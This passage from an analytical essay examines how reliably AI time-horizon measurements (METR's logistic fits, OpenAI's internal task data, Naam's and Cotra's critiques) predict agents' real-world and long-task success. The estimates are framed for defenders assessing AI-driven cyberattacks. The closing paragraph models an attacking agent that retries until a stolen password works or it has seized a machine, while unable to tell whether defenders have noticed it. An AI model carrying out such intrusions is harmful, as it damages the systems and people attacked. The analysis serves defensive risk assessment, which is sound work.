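| 5% horizon, logistic | 740 hours | 304 hours |

Opus 4.5's 5% horizon could be from 21 to 740 hours. On two of the curves, its 5% horizon is longer than that of Mythos Preview, a newer and much stronger model, which is hard to believe. The logistic curve has only two parameters per model, so failures on short tasks flatten the whole curve, which raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks.

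For a 40-hour horizon, the logistic slope used earlier (β = 0.6) gives a 5% horizon of 1,200 hours, compared with Ord's 173. A defender using Ord's figure would worry about chains that take one person a month, but one using 1,200 hours would worry about chains more than half as long as OC4's limit.

More testing could narrow this range, but it would be expensive. A model that succeeded on 5% of the 31 longest tasks in METR's January suite would complete only one or two of them. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Measuring a 5% horizon precisely would also take many tasks, and they would have to be long.

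The defender also needs to account for repeated attempts, which probably help an attacker less than they would if runs were independent. If every run had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 runs would give about an even chance of at least one success. But runs of the same task often all succeed or all fail, as GPT-5's did on about two-thirds of tasks near its horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found such unanimous results in 83% of all sets of attempts at a task, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

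### Whether test horizons match real work

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete OpenAI researchers' actual tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. On METR's curve, with the same slope as before, a model with a 40-hour horizon would complete about 90% of three-hour tasks, roughly twice OpenAI's 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks.

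Agents' success rates also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

Ramez Naam concludes from company data that benchmark horizons are badly misleading about real work. Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The corresponding estimates on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times longer. At METR's rate, a 33-fold gap equals about 18 months of progress.

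Those METR-scale estimates, though, are predicted from models' scores on a general index of AI capability rather than measured directly. Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon is four hours, only 15 times the OpenAI figure, although the agents in use at OpenAI by October were probably more capable than Mythos Preview.

Some of the gap may also arise because OpenAI's researchers know their own code, while METR's baseliners start without context. If this difference in familiarity accounts for the full factor of ten that Naam cites, the remaining gap is only three- or fourfold. An analyst who has already multiplied an attacker's hours by ten to allow for expertise should therefore not also apply the whole 33-fold correction.

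Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. Progress looks faster at lower success rates. Assuming the same logistic slope, OpenAI's gains between March and October amount to 1.7 doublings for the shorter tasks and 2.1 for the longer ones, or one doubling every 3.3 to 4 months, which is close to METR's 3.6. Agents may be getting better at long tasks while still failing some short ones for reasons that have little to do with length, such as missing context.

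Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that measured horizons can also be too low. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents have also written a web browser and a C compiler, which turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Both were imperfect, but they would have taken a person many weeks or months to write. These projects had very precise specifications, which a researcher's everyday request often lacks.

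During an attack, an agent can immediately check some results, such as whether a stolen password works or whether it has taken control of a machine, so it can keep trying until it succeeds. But it often can't tell whether a defender has noticed it, or whether it copied the files the attackers wanted. Its time horizon could therefore be much longer for breaking into a machine than for deciding which machine to attack next, and AISI's self-contained tasks mostly test breaking in.
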